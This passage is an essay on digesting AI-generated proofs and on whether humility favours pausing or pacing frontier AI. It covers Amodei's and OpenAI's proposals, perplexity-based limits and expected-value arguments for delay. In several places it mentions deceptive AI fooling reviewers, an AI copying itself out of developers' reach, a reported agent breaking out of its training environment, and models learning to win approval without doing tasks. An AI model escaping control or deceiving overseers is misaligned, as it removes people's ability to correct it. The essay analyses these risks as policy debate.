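The Riemann proof has been much harder to digest, though people began trying at once. Rubinstein posted the first version of his guide the day after the release and added about 100 pages the day after that, with help from three companies' AI tools. The new pages work through the simplest case in full. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so many people came to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof in Cambridge that the lecture theatre could barely hold them.

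An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A difficult estimate limits how large certain sums over the prime numbers can get.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line in Riemann's hypothesis, those sums would exceed the limit. So there is no zero on that side.
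3. The function has a symmetry that pairs zeros on the left with zeros on the right. So there are none on the left either, apart from the well-understood exceptions.

The atlas describes the second and third steps as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. So within days people understood how the proof fits together, but they still understood little of its hardest part. Someone who reads only the outline could easily think they understand the proof, which is the same illusion that Rozenblit and Keil found in people's understanding of zippers.

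About two weeks is too little time to judge whether people will ever fully understand it. The quick success with the Exponential Time Hypothesis also doesn't show that every AI proof has an 18-page version.

### Is a correct answer enough?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, before either of these results, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They say a solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new insights. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it until it could go into a textbook. The medallists say AI companies' rushed announcements leave out this work, and they fear that a flood of answers could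 do mathematics more harm than good.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had taken a similar view in June. It holds that a proof should show why a theorem is true as well as make it certain, and that credit and responsibility belong to humans. It suggests that journals might require a human description of the central arguments in AI-generated work, and formal verification where appropriate. The Riemann proof was formally verified on its first day, but so far there is only an outline of its central arguments written by humans.

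Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs were already too long for one person to absorb. He compares AI proofs to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without expertise.

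The comparison leaves out the engineers, who understand satellite navigation even though drivers don't, and can work out what has gone wrong when it fails. Somebody also understood each part of the long human proofs, as in Hardwig's experiment. Nguyen is right that people can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof, provided they understand its statement. But somebody also has to see which theorem applies to a new problem, or how to adapt the argument when no existing theorem quite fits. An AI may come to do this too, and people will then depend on it for more than the proof.

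Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, judge formal proofs by what people can do with them. Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean code verifying Fermat's Last Theorem, but they think the code probably has little lasting value because nobody had seriously doubted the theorem. Buzzard is continuing with his own formal proof. In another case, a team found it easier to throw away AI-generated code about sphere packing than to clean it up.

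They value a formal proof more when the result is in doubt, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They call the written version of that proof mostly incomprehensible. They also praise some work by AI companies that other mathematicians later built on, so they object more to how the companies present results than to who finds them.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that the declaration treats understanding as the correct goal, although mathematicians have always disagreed about the goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that. He agrees, though, that people learn from trying. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive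 powers that helped him years later.

That story is probably the best argument for worrying about AI's effect on human abilities. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, adds that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for getting good at producing them.

### Where the comparison with science fails

Scientists study things that aren't trying to fool them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener contrasted a physicist with a chess player. A physicist can try a dozen bad approaches and still succeed with the thirteenth, because nature doesn't change its behaviour to defeat his methods. A chess player who makes one mistake may lose to an alert opponent. Wiener concluded that a scientist's success depends mostly on his best moments, and a chess player's on his worst. Overseeing an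 AI with goals of its own could be more like the chess game.

Scientific institutions are bad at catching deception, even by humans. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers over several years. Reviewers and co-authors missed it, and he was caught in 2011 only because younger colleagues became suspicious and reported him. Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes. A deceptive AI system that can predict what they will check could be harder to catch than Stapel.

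Formal proof is an exception, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on the author's honesty. But formal proof can't replace the experiments scientists need to learn about the world.

Research also usually leaves time to correct mistakes. Kempe's wrong proof stood for 11 years without hurting anyone, and Hales could spend more than a decade removing the last 1% of doubt about his own proof. An AI may act too fast for human criticism to be useful, as Wiener warned, and some of its actions can't be undone. The referees' 99% certainty was enough to publish a paper about stacking spheres, but if someone is 99% sure that each of 1,000 AI-designed drugs is safe, and is well calibrated, they should expect about ten to be unsafe.

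## Does humility favour limiting AI or continuing to build it?

People who want to limit AI often argue that human judgement is weak and that some mistakes with AI could not be undone. Regulators could withdraw an unsafe AI-designed drug, though too late for some patients, but nobody could withdraw an AI that had copied itself out of its developers' reach. Opponents of limits also appeal to the weakness of human judgement, because the predictions of disaster depend on it too.

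### Who has to prove what?

The argument from humility to restraint goes roughly like this:

1. People can't reliably judge or correct a system that is far more capable than they are.
2. If such a system goes wrong, some of the damage may be impossible to undo.
3. When an action could do irreversible damage and nobody can reliably check it in advance, the people who want to take it should have to show that it is safe enough.

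So nobody should build such a system until they have shown this.

The first premise is probably true of very large capability gaps, although a less capable party can sometimes keep control when the other side's advantage doesn't help it escape. The third premise is a moral rule, and humility alone doesn't establish it. Medicine has a similar rule. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is both safe and effective before selling it. They can do this by running trials, but if nobody can judge a superintelligence, perhaps nobody can show that it is safe, in which case the rule amounts to a ban.

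The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a ban on developing superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think people would get only one try. Developers can test their safety methods on systems too weak to overpower them, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

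This is a good reason to doubt that a clean record with today's models would carry over to a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect the failure the book's title predicts.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues for caution without relying on such a confident prediction. In 2025 he compared AI development to driving one's family up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no signs or guardrails. A driver can have good reason to slow down without believing there is a cliff around the next bend. Later that year Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

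Bengio also wants people to build a different kind of AI, which he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict things, state how uncertain it was, and have no goals of its own. People could ask it how likely another system's plan was to cause harm. They would still need a reason to trust its answer, but it would have less motive to deceive them.

### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a milder kind of restraint. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

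In January, Amodei had sounded more worried about overreaction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complains about people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The two essays are compatible, because someone who bases policy on evidence should change the policy when the evidence changes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws requiring the companies that build the most advanced models to assess risks, accept outside testing and have independent evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

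He argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they train and test their models, so building AI isn't like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If so, the value of a delay depends mainly on what people do with it. Sixty days isn't long for this kind of work. Mathematicians took about that long to find the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

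### "Evolving limits"

On 30 November, the day news of Amodei's plan came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It cites the need to keep people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on "evolving limits" to how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

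Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, and that even a global surveillance regime might not be enough. The new proposal is consistent with this because it asks companies to agree on limits without trying to stop superintelligence altogether. But if stopping everyone is that hard, OpenAI's willingness to refrain is little guarantee that its rivals will do the same.

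Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of its training environment. But that was one company's decision about its own models, and the proposal doesn't yet commit anyone to a particular limit.

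### Perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Before each word or part of a word in a passage, the model gives a probability to everything that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to what actually came next.

| Actual next word | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| put | 1/16 | 1/8 |
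| the | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| kettle | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| on | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| All four multiplied together | 1/4,096 | 1/256 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 4 |

The last row is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product, with the fourth root used because there are four words. A lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words.

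Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from this stage. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In September he had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

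OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small change in the score accompanied a large change in what the models could do.

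In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But if Yudkowsky is right, people choosing a limit on this scale would be guessing which abilities it would allow.

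### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. This stage teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

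oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out some of Kaplan's figures in a table. The last column is Anthropic's index of a model's overall ability, on which higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best ability. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped it but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them.

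Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to game, because developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so an outsider can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their heights. Third, he argues that companies prevented from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This concern is reasonable, since rewarding a model for results can teach it to win approval without doing the task well.

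A limit on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that ability rose about 52% as fast among downloadable models with the same perplexity as among the best downloadable models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take nearly two years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed them to concentrate on other methods.

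### Can one number measure the gap?

Perplexity measures only the model, but the capability gap also depends on the people overseeing the model. They could narrow the gap with better tools without changing the model's perplexity. Comparing people and models directly on perplexity doesn't help measure the gap either. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token in a text, although people at the time could easily judge most of what those models wrote.

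Perplexity has an advantage over most tests because nobody needs to know the right answers. The text itself shows which word came next, so perplexity can still measure a model that is more capable than its examiners. By contrast, MMLU, the set of exam questions that forecasters misjudged, stopped being useful as models approached the top score. Understanding AI explains that nobody can honestly score much above 93% on it, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

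Planting faults in a system's work and counting how many its overseers catch would be a more direct test of oversight. Altman and Brockman seem to accept something like this, since they say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could then treat perplexity as a signal to run these harder tests, though they are imperfect.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of that research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. Using several measures is probably better than relying on one, but somebody still has to decide how to interpret them together.

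In October the research organisation METR tried to do this for AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

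### The case against restraint

Humility also gives people reasons to distrust limits on AI. No AI catastrophe has happened on the scale that people fear, so nobody has a record of predicting one, and nobody can check whether those who put the risk at 50% are better calibrated than those who put it at 1%. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there are no past superintelligences to provide comparable data. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

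Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as Yudkowsky did about chess, that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The distinction is sound, but people are sure about ice because they have seen it melt many times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. Humility therefore counts equally against near-certainty of doom and near-certainty that all will go well, so Bengio's argument mostly still holds.

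Amodei wants a delay, but he acknowledges that it would also do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, slowing AI by a year would lead to many preventable deaths. He also worries that refusing to build AI would leave authoritarian governments to build it.

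The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution more generally. A rule that forbids anything that might cause serious harm also forbids many precautions, because they might cause serious harm too. Supporters of restraint can answer this objection by comparing the possible harms of limiting AI with those of continuing to build it, but then they have to do more than point to what nobody knows.

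Lawmakers may also write rules that don't fit the technology. A writer on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, complains that many American bills treat AI as static and uniform, and urges legislators to match Amodei's humility about where it is going. In 2023, for example, President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than that. The order, which President Trump has since revoked, would not have required Anthropic to report those models.

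Mistakes like this are a reason to make rules easy to revise. They are a poor argument against having rules, because the threshold failed by being too loose, and having no rule would have allowed even more.

### Resilience and "regulatory capture"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, a government could fund defences against cyberattacks, require companies to report incidents, and protect employees who reveal dangers. Most of these measures would be useful whether AI proved to be an ordinary technology or a much more dangerous one, so people who disagree about which is more likely could still support them.

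They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, and if everyone depended on the same few systems, one flaw could affect everyone at once. That risk is serious, and it resembles Rost's worry about checks that fail together.

Resilience depends on people being able to recover, so it works less well against a disaster that nobody survives or that leaves people unable to regain control. How far resilience can replace restraint therefore depends on how likely such disasters are, which is what the two sides disagree about.

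Amodei's opponents have also questioned his motives. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that benefit it at the public's expense.

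Anthropic does have something to gain. A rich company can afford outside testing more easily than a new competitor can, and a law that Anthropic helped design would probably suit Anthropic. But a plan can be good for both its author and everyone else, and some of the details count against Sacks's charge. The Lawfare writer notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. The proposed wait would bind whichever company had just built a much stronger model, which might well be Anthropic, and could give its rivals time to catch up.

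Goldman's advice to consider an expert's interests applies to everyone in this debate, including investors who would profit from fewer rules. It gives the public a reason to look for independent evidence on each proposal, but it doesn't show which side is right.

### When is waiting worth it?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Waiting is worthwhile when

*r* × *L* > *B*

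Here *r* is the reduction in the chance of disaster from waiting, *L* is the loss if disaster happens, and *B* is the benefit people give up by waiting. In a made-up example, waiting a year means giving up one year of AI's benefits (*B* = 1), and a disaster would be as bad as losing 100 such years (*L* = 100). Waiting is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

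Dana and Erik both admit they don't know how much waiting a year would help. Each thinks it could cut the chance of disaster by anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percentage points.

| Cut in the chance of disaster | Dana's probability | Erik's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 25% | 40% |
| 0.1 points | 25% | 40% |
| 1 point | 25% | 17% |
| 10 points | 25% | 3% |
| Average cut | 2.78 points | 0.51 points |
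| Average cut × loss of 100 | 2.78 | 0.51 |
| Is it worth giving up 1? | Yes | No |

Dana and Erik are both humble about the size of the effect, but they reach opposite conclusions. Nearly all of the difference comes from the largest cut, which Dana gives a 25% chance and Erik gives 3%. Neither can find the right figure just by admitting uncertainty.

If Erik counted the lives of future generations, he might put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100. His result would then be 5.1, and he would want to wait too. This is why people who worry about extinction often think even a small reduction in risk justifies a long delay.

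But waiting can also increase the risk. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30% chance that waiting would let a less careful developer get ahead, and that this would raise the chance of disaster by 10 points. She keeps her old estimates for the other 70%. On average, waiting now raises the chance of disaster by about 1.1 points, and the greater the loss from a disaster, the worse waiting becomes. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether other developers would wait too, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both want shared rules.

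### What a delay can teach

The same formula applies when people can learn something during the wait, but they then have to work out how much the learning would reduce the risk. Suppose that a planned AI system has a 90% chance of being safe, which would bring a benefit of 20, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100. Building it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

That is better than never building it, which is worth 0. But developers could also study the design for a year, which would reduce the payoff by 1, and then build it only if they found nothing wrong.

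| What the year's research achieves | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| It finds nothing, even if the system is dangerous | 7 |
| It has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous system | 12 |
| It is certain to detect a dangerous system | 17 |
| It has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous system and a 25% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one | 7.5 |

Waiting is better than building now in the second and third rows. In the first, waiting only wastes a year. In the last, the research catches as many dangerous systems as in the second row, but the losses from false alarms are too large for waiting to be worthwhile.

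Irreversibility matters because it prevents people from building first and learning from the result. If the developers could switch a dangerous system off before it did much harm, the loss might be only 5. Building now would then be worth 17.5, slightly more than waiting for perfect research. Writing about the development of wild land in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that an irreversible choice has an extra cost when people expect to know more later, even if its average benefits appear to exceed its costs.

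Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people a new medicine would have saved. A government that set up global surveillance to enforce a ban might be reluctant to give it up. But a delay usually leaves people free to build the system later, whereas an AI that has escaped human control may leave them no choice. This is an advantage of waiting, though its size depends on what people would learn in the meantime.

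If MIRI is right that experience with weaker systems teaches people little about a superintelligence, a wait of 60 to 90 days spent studying current models won't teach them much about it either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and want a far longer halt, during which people might find ways to make humans more intelligent. Anyone who thinks the lessons do carry over has a better reason both to support Amodei's short wait and to keep building systems weak enough to study safely.

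A fixed-length wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Altman and Brockman's rule would make companies wait until they could demonstrate adequate safeguards, which fits the calculation better. But a company eager to move on would be a poor judge of its own safeguards, and Altman and Brockman haven't said who else would decide.
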